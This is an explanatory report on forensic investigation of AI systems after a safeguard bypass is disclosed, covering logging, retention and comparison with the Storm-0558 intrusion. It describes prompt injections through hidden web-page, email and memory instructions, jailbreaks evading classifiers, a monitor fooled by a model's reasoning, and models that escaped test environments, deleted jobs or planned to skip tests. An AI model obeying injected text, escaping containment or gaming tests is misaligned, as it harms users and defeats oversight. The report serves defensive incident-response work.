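# How operators investigate past AI incidents after a new bypass is disclosed

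## Why a newly disclosed bypass sends operators back to their logs

A bypass is any method that gets an AI system past a safeguard or out of its permitted environment. A bypass that consists only of prompts is usually called a jailbreak. Security researchers, rival companies, governments and AI models themselves find bypasses, sometimes months after the method first became possible. The operator is whoever runs the model for others and holds its logs, whether a laboratory, a cloud platform or a company deploying an AI product. Once a bypass is known, the operator has to block it and find out whether anyone used it earlier, whom that affected and what resulted. This requires a retrospective search, which looks through stored records for signs of something nobody knew about when the system made them.

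After operators fix a bypass, they still need to find out whether anyone has already used it. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government put export controls on the model after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got round its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considered the technique minor, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. The filter only acts on requests from 1 July, when it entered public service, so finding out whether anyone had used the technique during the three days of public access in June requires checking stored traffic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* gives this kind of work as the reason the company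 requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, a rule that it says has real downsides with customers.

### What happens when a model answers a request

When a user sends a message to a language model, the software around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the text the model will work from. This text, the context, includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which accompany every use through a given interface), the conversation so far, and any documents or stored memories the software has fetched. An investigator who has only the user's message is missing part of what produced the reply. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that the context is usually lost after the request unless the operator logs it.

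The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second, so operators cannot tell from a stored prompt alone whether a bypass worked. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, treats this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing events.

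An agent is a model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. The model itself only writes text. When that text contains a tool call in the agreed format, the scaffolding carries it out, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. A session's transcript is the ordered record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. The transcript is part of the system's telemetry, which is all the data a running system records about itself. An agent's actions may also leave traces in the logs of the mail servers or websites it used, and those logs often belong to someone else.

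Developers safeguard a model by training it to decline dangerous requests and by adding classifiers, which are separate models that score text or actions for a given kind of harm and may block or flag them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that scores the prompt first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, reading each batch together with the prompt. To save computing power, a classifier that needs little of it screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part (about a tenth, in one version) to one that needs more.

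Some checks on agents can run before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for test environments that blocks a suspect tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Other checks run offline on stored transcripts, hours or weeks later. Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls among the further layers around Fable 5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports stacking safeguards in general because none of them reliably prevents harm in every context.

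### Did someone exploit the system, or did the model misbehave?

An investigator puts both questions to the same records, but the evidence that answers one may be worthless for the other.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but an operator in that position would also want to know whether an attacker had exploited it before the researchers found it. To find out, the operator would need the emails the assistant took in, the text it produced, and any record of data sent to an outside address, with timestamps and account identifiers to establish whose data it was. The users' own messages would not help, because the users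 typed nothing unusual. If the operator finds one malicious email, its text may help locate the others.

Ezell and colleagues also mention a case with no intruder, in which a user gave an agent remote command-line access to a computer. The agent made changes the user had not intended and left the machine unusable. A search for hostile instructions would find none, so investigators need the wording of the task, the agent's permissions, each command in order, the machine's output, and the reasoning the agent wrote between commands. Even with all of that, someone has to judge whether the agent overstepped a clear instruction or followed a vague one too far.

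Ezell and colleagues identify which records help investigate which causes of an incident. They distinguish system factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action. The last term isn't meant to imply that the agent has a humanlike mind. In their scheme, user prompts and outside documents help only with contextual factors, and scaffolding logs only with system factors. Reasoning traces, outputs and actions help with all three. An operator that stores only prompts can therefore look for attackers to some extent, but has very little evidence for judging its own model.

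An attack and a fault in the model can look alike from outside. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which poisoned entries in a shared memory looked like misalignment in the model. A team that saw only the agent's final answers might have retrained the model and left the poisoned entries in place. The opposite mistake is to assume an attacker. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask investigators to keep considering a null hypothesis they call benign but harmful behaviour, in which the model functions faithfully and nobody attacks it, but its output still does damage.

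The same events can also leave one organization asking who acted and another asking why. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face had to trace an intruder, while OpenAI had to explain its own models' conduct. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares such incidents, accordingly grades confidence in who acted separately from confidence in why. For one case at Anthropic, in which an unmonitored agent deleted computing jobs, it gives medium confidence on who acted and low confidence on why.

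### Why live monitoring leaves both questions open

An operator that runs classifiers on every request still can't rely on its alert log to find past uses of a new bypass. A monitor detects what its builders knew to look for, and a bypass that evaded it left no alert. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flags 0.05% of traffic, so any session that evaded it is in the other 99.95%. The alerts also aren't a list of attackers, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

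The history of these classifiers shows that operators can learn about attacks late. An earlier generation judged prompts and replies separately. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two families of attack that exploited this with text that looked harmless in isolation but was harmful when read with the rest of the exchange. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against that generation. Against a replacement that reads prompt and reply together, they found 2 in about 226,000, roughly half the rate. A two-stage version that uses less compute did about as well in the same kind of test, but experts working outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, meaning ones that work on most questions in a dangerous field. The latest version has held up better, with no universal jailbreak found in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. That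 is good evidence about the attacks people tried. But before the earlier generation was tested, a session that used one of the undiscovered attacks could have triggered no alert, just like a harmless session.

A disclosure changes what old records mean, and it can do so even for records that somebody has already examined. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and let the run continue. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

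Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors on transcripts of its 2026 incidents and found that they would have missed the one it considered most worrying, because the model had written that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated that as true. Monitoring can also miss incidents when it doesn't cover every transcript. Before that summer, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

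Once an operator knows about the bypass, it can build a better monitor and run it on past activity, but only where it kept the logs.

### From disclosure to notification

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide forensic work on AI systems into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. Their scheme starts from a known incident. After a bypass is disclosed, the operator knows of a method but may not know of any incident, so the work follows a longer sequence: disclosure, preservation, search, confirmation, reconstruction, explanation and notification.

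A disclosure may include little detail about the bypass. When the order to suspend Fable 5 came, Anthropic complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of the technique. The operator has to turn whatever it receives into testable claims about which models and configurations the bypass affects, what traces it would leave, and the earliest date it could have worked.

Operators preserve the evidence before searching it, because automatic deletion continues while engineers write queries. They suspend deletion, copy the logs, and record which versions of the model, system prompt and classifiers were running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add two things to these steps: cryptographic hashes, which reveal any later change to a file, and a log of everyone who handled the evidence. They warn that document stores and agent memories keep changing, so a copy captures them only at one moment,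 which may be well after the events in question.

Operators search the remaining records for possible uses of the bypass, then examine each candidate closely to confirm it. Some will be ordinary work that resembles the bypass, and some will be attempts that the model refused. For the confirmed cases, operators reconstruct the sequence of events, including which account, commands and systems were involved and whose data was affected. They can finish this and still not know why the model did what it did.

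Explaining an incident is the slowest stage of an investigation and the one most likely to need correcting. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it revised that account and said it should not have made such strong claims about what its model believed based on what the model had said. *Deviant Machines* observes that the finding about who had acted never changed.

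Notifying the affected organisations is logically the last step, but it cannot wait for a settled explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified three incidents on 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, about six weeks before it published the revised explanation. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

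How far an operator can get through this sequence depends heavily on a few numbers. For example, a hypothetical operator serves 2 million sessions a day and keeps each record for 30 days (its retention window) before deleting it. On day 120, someone discloses a bypass that had worked since day 0.

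## What computer security learned from late discoveries

On day 120, that operator can still read about 60 million sessions and has already deleted about 180 million. Computer security teams have long worked with gaps like this, because attackers often find a software flaw before its maker does. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes a year of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before the patch comes out. Installing the patch doesn't remove attackers who got in during that week.

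### How security teams search backwards

Once a flaw is public, a security team patches it and then carries out a compromise assessment, a search of the organisation's systems for signs of a current or past intruder. The team usually begins with indicators of compromise. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines these as technical traces suggesting that an attack is imminent, is under way or may already have happened. Examples include the network address of an attacker's server and the hash of a malicious file. The first victim or the software's maker typically circulates a list of indicators, and other organisations search their own systems for matches.

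An indicator finds only activity that somebody has already seen. To catch variants, teams also write detection rules that describe behaviour, such as an application opening mailboxes it has never opened before. They can run a new rule over both old and incoming logs, provided the old logs are in a usable form. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a directive to US federal agencies, distinguishes "searchable" logs, to which analysts can apply a rule immediately, from "retrievable" logs, which they have to prepare first, for instance by moving them from an archive into faster storage.

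Nelson and colleagues tell teams to check other likely targets besides the machines they know an attacker targeted. A team that skips this step may underestimate the incident and leave the attacker at work elsewhere. The guidance also covers the later work of establishing the sequence of events, finding the root cause, and preserving the integrity and origin of the evidence. When its 2012 predecessor was published, incidents were relatively rare and teams usually dealt with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the evidence has to last that long.

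Because some evidence disappears in seconds, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) advises investigators to collect evidence in order of volatility, from the most short-lived to the most durable. Its example order is the processor's registers and cache, memory and running processes, temporary files, the disk, logs held on other machines, and archived media. It recommends collecting first and analysing later, and warns against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, since that wipes its memory. It also recommends recording how far each machine's clock is off, because a small error can reverse the apparent order of two events.

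None of this helps if nobody recorded the evidence. Security specialists call preparation for this problem forensic readiness. Tan's *Forensic Readiness* (2001) defined its aims as getting as much usable evidence as possible from an incident and spending as little as possible to do so. Robert Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) starts with the situations in which an organisation might need evidence, then works out what it should collect. Most victims of a 2023 break-in at Microsoft had not done this planning for their own email.

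### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the email of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts around the world. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which links the group to the Chinese government.

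The attackers, Storm-0558, got in without passwords by signing their own login tokens with a Microsoft key they had obtained. A token is a digital pass that Microsoft's identity system issues when someone logs in to the company's email service. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail servers accept any token with a valid signature. The key Storm-0558 used dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail servers checked tokens meant it also worked for business and government accounts.

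The State Department caught the intrusion using MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to mailboxes. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used this log to spot unusual access. On 16 June the rule raised several alerts. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but staff investigated and that same day contacted Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion.

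Customers could see that log only if they paid for Microsoft's premium auditing product. The State Department had it through a G5 licence, but few if any of the other victims did. Buying the licence wasn't enough either. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and the State Department's rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.

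The Commerce Department had no such licence. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June and switched on the better logging, but could not provide those logs for the earlier weeks because it had never collected them. Microsoft first reported that the attackers had got into Commerce's data on 21 June. Other audit logs later showed that they had got in on 6 June. Commerce had to assess the damage from portions of its general audit logs and a list of network addresses. British victims lacked the better logging too, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

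Microsoft was in a better position to identify victims because it had an almost perfect indicator. After it revoked the stolen key, no legitimate system was using that key, so any new token signed with it had to be a forgery. Microsoft used this indicator and the attackers' signing software, which it had also obtained, to guide its log search. It believes it has identified exactly who the group targeted.

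The start of the intrusion is less certain. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because standard logs went back only 30 days. Microsoft's date is 32 days before the State Department's call, about as far back as such logs would reach. But Microsoft also found that the first malicious activity came only days after the group set up its servers, which is some evidence against a much earlier start, at least through those servers.

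Microsoft could not establish how or when the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and gave each one to a team. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It then realised that it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, a connection with a 2021 intrusion in which the same group got into its corporate network. When the review ended, nobody could say whether the attackers had taken other keys or whether the route they used was still open.

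The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep those logs while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. For some especially valuable logs, it suggested ten years or more. It also wanted customers to get logs of all access to their business data at no extra charge, kept for at least six months by default. The advice on keys bases the retention period on how long a stolen key could do damage, which is a better starting point than a fixed number of days.

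### How long logs last and how long intruders stay

The US government had already tried to solve the problem in 2021, when the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31, ordering agencies to keep more logs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told its government customers that logs had to be kept for 30 months, the first 12 in storage that staff can search instantly and the other 18 in slower storage. Agencies had until August 2023 to reach the third tier, which meant meeting the logging requirements for systems at every level of importance.

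Most agencies missed the deadline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 3 of 23 agencies had reached tier 3, 3 were at tier 1, and 17 were at tier 0, labeled "not effective". GovExec (2023) identified the three at tier 3 as the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture. GAO blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties with logging, and limits on sharing threat information.

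The State Department is not on that list, although it had caught Storm-0558 two months before the deadline. It did so with one well-chosen log and people who knew what normal access looked like. An agency could have met every storage requirement and still missed the intrusion if nobody had written the rule. The storage requirement was more relevant to the question Microsoft couldn't answer. If Storm-0558 did take the key during the 2021 intrusion, which began that April, then logs kept for 30 months would still have covered the theft when the State Department called 26 months later. (The rule applied to federal agencies' systems, so it would not have required Microsoft to keep those particular logs.)

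On 22 May 2026, OMB director Vought rescinded M-21-31. The new directive credits it with improving agencies' basic capabilities but describes keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" as unworkable and too expensive for most of them. Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, a guide by a company that sells log-search software, adds that agencies struggled to search across separate tools and inconsistent formats. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for 6 months and retrievable for 12. However, an agency could meet every deadline in the directive and still fall short of the 6-month minimum, because the highest maturity level with a deadline requires only 3 months of searchable logs. The 6-month requirement appears only at the next level, which has no deadline.

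Whether a year is enough depends on how long intruders stay hidden, a figure known as dwell time. The latest annual numbers are in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations the firm carried out in 2025:

| Cases investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All cases | median 14 days (11 the year before) |
| Espionage | median 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | median 122 days |
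| Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor | average 393 days |

Logs kept for 30 days would cover a typical intrusion, but not a typical espionage case. Mandiant warns that the common 90-day retention period leaves BRICKSTORM victims unable to find out how the attackers got in. The new federal minimum of one year is 28 days shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, which the old minimum of 30 months would have covered easily.

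These figures probably understate the problem. They include only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated, so they leave out intruders who are still hidden. Investigators also date the start of an intrusion from whatever evidence survives, so if the earliest logs have expired or the attacker erased them, the intrusion will look shorter than it was. Mandiant notes that an organisation without the logs to prove what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and disclose that.

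Victims also often learn of an intrusion from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, an outside party told them 34% of the time, and the attackers told them 14% of the time.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI operators can follow computer security's advice about keeping evidence with few changes, but its methods for recognising an attack in that evidence are harder to reuse.

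In the Storm-0558 case, the sign of the attack was unmistakable because a forged token had to carry the stolen key's signature to work, but many victims had no log in which to look for it. An AI operator can have a complete record of a session and still have no reliable way to tell that it contains a bypass, because a jailbreak has no such fixed part. A user can reword it, translate it or spread it over several harmless-looking messages, so searching for the exact wording in a disclosure will find only people who copied it.

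Conventional security faces a milder form of the same difficulty. Kutscher argues that fixed indicators are no longer sufficient because attackers change their servers quickly and build custom malware that runs only in memory. He recommends looking for departures from normal behaviour, as the State Department's rule did. An operator searching for a bypass needs a similar method that judges the meaning of a conversation, and will have to accept false alarms, as the State Department did.

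Deciding what counts as normal is also harder with AI incidents. Storm-0558 had no right to open those mailboxes, whatever it did inside them, but someone using a jailbreak often has a valid account and uses the product's ordinary interface. Nelson and colleagues use a definition of an incident from US law that can cover such cases, because it includes violations of acceptable use policies as well as unauthorised access. But to establish such a violation, the investigator has to judge what the person asked for and what the model supplied. A request to find flaws in a program could come from an attacker or from the program's maintainer.

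The comparison with computer security is also weak when investigators re-run an event. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to recreate what Storm-0558 had done. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it used similar, legitimately generated tokens to extract email through the same interface. Investigators later examined the attackers' tools and confirmed that the recreation was accurate apart from the forgery. CISA concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. An investigator can draw that conclusion from a few trials when the software handles the same request the same way each time. A language model's output is random, so a single re-run that ends in a refusal doesn't show that the original attempt failed.

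The comparison with computer security works much better once an AI agent acts on other systems. An agent that escapes its test environment makes network connections, uses accounts and runs commands, leaving the same sort of traces as a human intruder. When OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could treat much of the problem as ordinary forensic work. Fixed indicators also help operators. After confirming one malicious session, an operator can search elsewhere for the same account, destination address or hostile document, even if the prompts have nothing in common.

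The order of volatility also applies to AI services, though the list of evidence is different. It would probably start with any context the operator hasn't yet logged, followed by the temporary machine an agent works on, then its stored memories and the documents it consulted, and then transcripts awaiting automatic deletion. Account records and the model itself usually last longer. The warning against shutting down too early applies too, because ending a misbehaving agent's task may also delete the machine it was using. Nelson and colleagues recognise a trade-off, since an attacker left running to provide more evidence can do more damage. Where the infrastructure allows it, the operator can ease this trade-off by cutting off the agent's network access and copying the machine before deleting it.

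The older privacy rules are a poor fit for these investigations. Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators not to collect material from places they wouldn't normally look, such as personal files, unless they have sufficient indication of a real incident. After a bypass is disclosed, the operator may have no such indication about any particular customer. An analyst can check a log of mailbox access without reading anyone's email, but searching for past uses of a bypass generally requires software, and sometimes people, to read conversations that are nearly all innocent.

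Forensic readiness requires more records for an AI service than for a mail server. The model version, system prompt, sampling settings and classifier thresholds can all change from week to week, so the operator has to record them as they change, not just when someone discloses a bypass. A team that finds a bypass prompt in an old transcript but has no record of the configuration can't tell which safeguards the prompt had to get past that day.

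## What has to be recorded, and what logging standards require

Suppose an employee asks their company's AI agent to compare three suppliers' prices and email a summary to a colleague. One supplier's web page contains instructions, hidden from human visitors, for any AI agent that reads it to email the latest contract to an outside address. The agent reads the page, opens a confidential contract, sends it to that address, and then sends the colleague a good summary. Specialists call this an indirect prompt injection because the hostile instructions come from material the agent reads rather than from its user. Two months later, a researcher publishes the trick, and the company has to find out whether anyone has used it there. How much it can find out depends on what its software recorded on the day of the attack.

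### What each kind of record shows

The minimum record is metadata about each request: the account, a session identifier, the time, the model requested, and the number of input and output tokens. Without it, an investigator who finds the hostile text in an old log can't tell whose session it was, when it took place, or whom to notify, and can't match the session with the mail server's records. Token counts can also help show what happened in a session. If the input grows by 20,000 tokens between two requests, the agent has probably just read a long document. Ezell and colleagues would also record the location and an identifier for each component of the system, with the user's identity anonymised.

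The user types very little of the text an agent's model receives. When the context outgrows the model's limit, the scaffolding drops some of the text or replaces it with a summary, so a saved chat history can differ from what the model received. If the scaffolding cut off the supplier's page before the hidden instructions, the model never received them and something else caused the email. Or the summary might have left out an instruction the employee wrote an hour earlier, that contracts must not leave the company. To check for such differences, an investigator needs an exact copy of the text the scaffolding sent to the model.

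Investigators also need to know which model version and system prompt were in use. Providers often let customers request a model by a general name that points to different releases over time, so the name in the request may not identify the release that responded. A record of the model version also would not show a change to the system prompt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations after someone modified its system prompt.

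Ezell and colleagues recommend logging every change to training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding. Operators can't easily predict which change will matter. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself. Operators should also log classifier versions.

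Sampling settings include the temperature and, where the service supports one, a seed, which is a number that starts off the random choices. These settings reveal little about what happened in a session. They are useful mainly for re-running it, because a re-run at a different temperature would test a differently configured model.

The prompt shows what someone attempted, and the output shows whether it worked. An agent's chain of thought may also show how it got from the request to the action. Ezell and colleagues mention an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. In the supplier case, the reasoning might show that the agent mistook the hidden text for part of the employee's request. This would be evidence but not proof, because a chain of thought doesn't always include everything that influenced the model.

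The company may not have the model's full reasoning. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* found that OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine, can store only the reasoning that the model's provider returns. For Claude and Gemini, the provider returns summaries and, in some cases, an encrypted version of the reasoning. The summaries can still be useful, and the study found those from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive.

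Classifier scores are easy to throw away because a score below the threshold triggers nothing. Suppose the company's classifier flags any page that scores above 0.5. If the supplier's page scored 0.46, a slightly lower threshold would have stopped the attack. If it scored 0.02, changing the threshold won't help and the classifier needs retraining. Stored scores also let the operator easily list candidates after a disclosure, such as every session that scored between 0.3 and 0.5. An operator that kept only the alerts would have to run a classifier over all its old traffic to get that list.

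A useful record of a tool call includes the tool's name, the arguments the agent supplied and the result that came back. The name alone proves little. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer asks an agent to summarise reports of problems in a software project. Hidden instructions in one report make the agent leak the developer's credentials and delete the project's history, yet the logs show only a series of seemingly legitimate tool calls. In the supplier case, the arguments would reveal the attack because they include the file's name and the outside address. The result is weaker evidence. A success report from an email tool usually means that a server accepted the message, which may still have bounced.

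Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the tool's state before and after the agent used it, and whose credentials gave the agent access. The record should include the available tools' descriptions too, because attackers can hide instructions in them.

For retrieved documents, the investigator needs the text the agent received, or at least a hash of it to compare with copies found elsewhere. A web address isn't enough, because the attacker could remove the hidden text the next day, and an investigator who visited the page two months later would find an ordinary price list. The same applies to the agent's memory. OpenClaw's standing instructions have the agent read its two most recent daily memory files when a session starts. If a hostile page got the agent to save a note there, a later session could go wrong with nothing suspicious in the user's messages or the pages the agent visited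 during that session.

Network logs usually come from outside the agent's software, so investigators can use them to check the other records. They are especially useful when an agent has a shell, because one tool call can start a script that makes fifty connections. They rarely show content, though, since most traffic is encrypted. Researchers who captured the traffic of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents, could see its connections to OpenAI's servers but not the messages, which they did not try to decrypt.

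### Investigating the poisoned page

If the company kept only metadata, its investigators might know that the employee's account ran a four-minute session at 14:02, in which the agent fetched three web pages, opened a file and sent two emails. The mail server's log might show that a message with a large attachment went to an unfamiliar address at 14:05. Together, these records are good evidence that a file left the company through the agent, but they don't show why. The metadata could look the same whether the employee asked for the file to be sent, the agent picked the wrong recipient, or a web page hijacked the agent, though the employee would be an obvious suspect.

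To find the session, the investigators would need the attacker's address from the disclosure. Otherwise, they would have to examine every session in which an agent emailed an attachment outside the company.

With transcripts, investigators could search for the hidden text or similar wording. The transcripts would show the employee's harmless request, the page as the browsing tool returned it, and then the agent opening the contract and emailing it to an address that appears on the page but nowhere in the employee's messages. This makes an attack through the page by far the best explanation. The employee could still have planted the text and sent the agent to find it, but showing that would take evidence from outside the transcripts.

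The transcript also shows that the model read the hidden text, since the agent had no other source for the address. But a transcript built from the chat history might not include everything the model received. If the company's system prompt banned sending contracts to outsiders, the transcript might not show whether that rule was in the model's input when it sent the email. It also wouldn't explain why the classifier let the page through.

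With every kind of record, the investigators could answer those questions. If the scaffolding had dropped the rule, the company would have to repair the scaffolding. If the rule was there and the model broke it, the company would need better defences against hostile instructions, and the model's developer would want to know. The classifier's score and version would show how close it came to catching the page. A hash of the attachment would identify which draft of the contract leaked, so the company would know what to tell the other party. Network logs would show whether the agent's machine made any other unexplained connections, and memory records would show whether the agent had saved anything from the page. The investigators still wouldn't know who wrote the hidden text and would have only limited evidence about why the model obeyed it.

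### What agents leave behind in practice

Ezell and colleagues group the information investigators need into three kinds. Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of the model and of every component around it, including filters and classifiers. System documentation and access covers versions, change logs and settings, as well as secure access to the model in severe cases. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it and what happened when the agent used it.

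They also separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer or deployer should keep in case an investigator asks for it. A report might contain redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools, while the operator keeps the complete logs. Tool information is probably the easiest to overlook. If an agent uses a browser, its log may contain only snapshots, which might not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Some details, such as which software libraries were installed, may exist only on the user's computer, so the developer would have to ask for them.

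This is a proposal for which records operators should keep. Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's assistant, but they had only public information, so they could suggest contributing factors but not establish why the assistant complied. The case is good evidence that public accounts leave out what investigators need, but it can't show how much the full records would have helped.

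*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* examined what one agent, OpenClaw, leaves on disk. The researchers installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and copied the disk after each. They compared successive copies to see which files each action had changed. They also read the program's source code to learn where it stores data.

The richest source was the session transcript, which contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, the reasoning the provider returned, any change of model, and each tool call with an identifier linking it to its result. When a session is deleted, OpenClaw renames the transcript file and removes it from the index instead of erasing it, so an investigator may still be able to read it.

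From these findings the researchers built a taxonomy of five "planes", each covering a different aspect of the agent:

| Plane | What it covers | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the agent arrived at its actions | Reasoning text or summaries |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings, persona files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information it had accumulated | Memory files, user profile |
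| Communication | Who exchanged messages with it, and through which channels | Chat messages, uploaded files |
| Actions and effects | What it did | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs |

A single transcript can contribute to all five. The researchers compared the taxonomy with published inventories of evidence from AutoGen and from ChatGPT's mobile app, and all the AI-specific evidence fitted. This is a modest test, since it covers only two systems, both already examined by other people. But it did show that the AutoGen investigators had not considered reasoning traces or structured records of actions as kinds of evidence, which a checklist would have prompted them to look for.

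The most serious gap in OpenClaw's records is that the program does not store the text the model received. It sometimes keeps a list of the memory and configuration files it inserted, but that list can disappear or describe only the latest state. Investigators can partly rebuild an old memory file from the agent's reads and edits in the transcript, but the transcript does not record changes the user made by hand.

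It is also hard to tell which tools the agent had at the time. The runtime logs contain snapshots of the available tools, but the snapshots aren't labelled by session, so an investigator has to match them by time. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when its logging starts up, so the company with the poisoned page would normally have lost these logs about two months before it knew it needed them. It would also have lost a way to detect tampering, because a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript.

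Even surviving records can mislead. An OpenClaw agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, whose transcript labels the parent agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An investigator who read only that transcript could blame the employee for the parent agent's instructions. Identical requests can also leave different traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, OpenClaw could create a scheduled job or edit a file of periodic tasks, so a missing scheduled job doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder.

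The study covered OpenClaw's core functions on one Linux system and left out network traffic and the computer's working memory. An operator that hosts its own agents could record much more. But the study shows that a widely used agent can keep a detailed transcript and still lack several records an investigator would want.

### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

Many developers install logging software that follows OpenTelemetry instead of designing their own logs. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry so that different companies' tools can read it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what this software should record about calls to a model. A span is the record of one operation, including when it started and ended. Each field has a requirement level, which binds software that follows the conventions but has no legal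 force.

For a call to a model, only the type of operation and the provider's name are always required. The conversation identifier and the requested model are required when available, and the seed is required if the request includes one. The temperature, the token counts and the name of the model that answered are only recommended. In the example values, the request is for "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613", so the requested name alone may not identify the exact model that answered.

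The conventions make recording system instructions, messages to and from the model, tool arguments and tool results opt-in, because they are often large and may contain sensitive information. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, considers this the better default in its guide *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*. It is better for privacy, but a company that installs software that follows the conventions and never changes the settings will have little more than metadata when someone discloses a bypass.

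Developers who want to record content can put it in the spans or store it separately and have the spans refer to it. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, since it allows separate access controls. Separate storage can also help investigators because telemetry systems often keep only a sample of spans to save space. Under the conventions, software that supports separate storage should hand over the content whether or not it keeps the span.

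Opting in doesn't guarantee a complete record. The software may let developers shorten messages before storing them. For documents retrieved by a search, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a relevance score, so a log can follow the conventions without containing any of the document's text.

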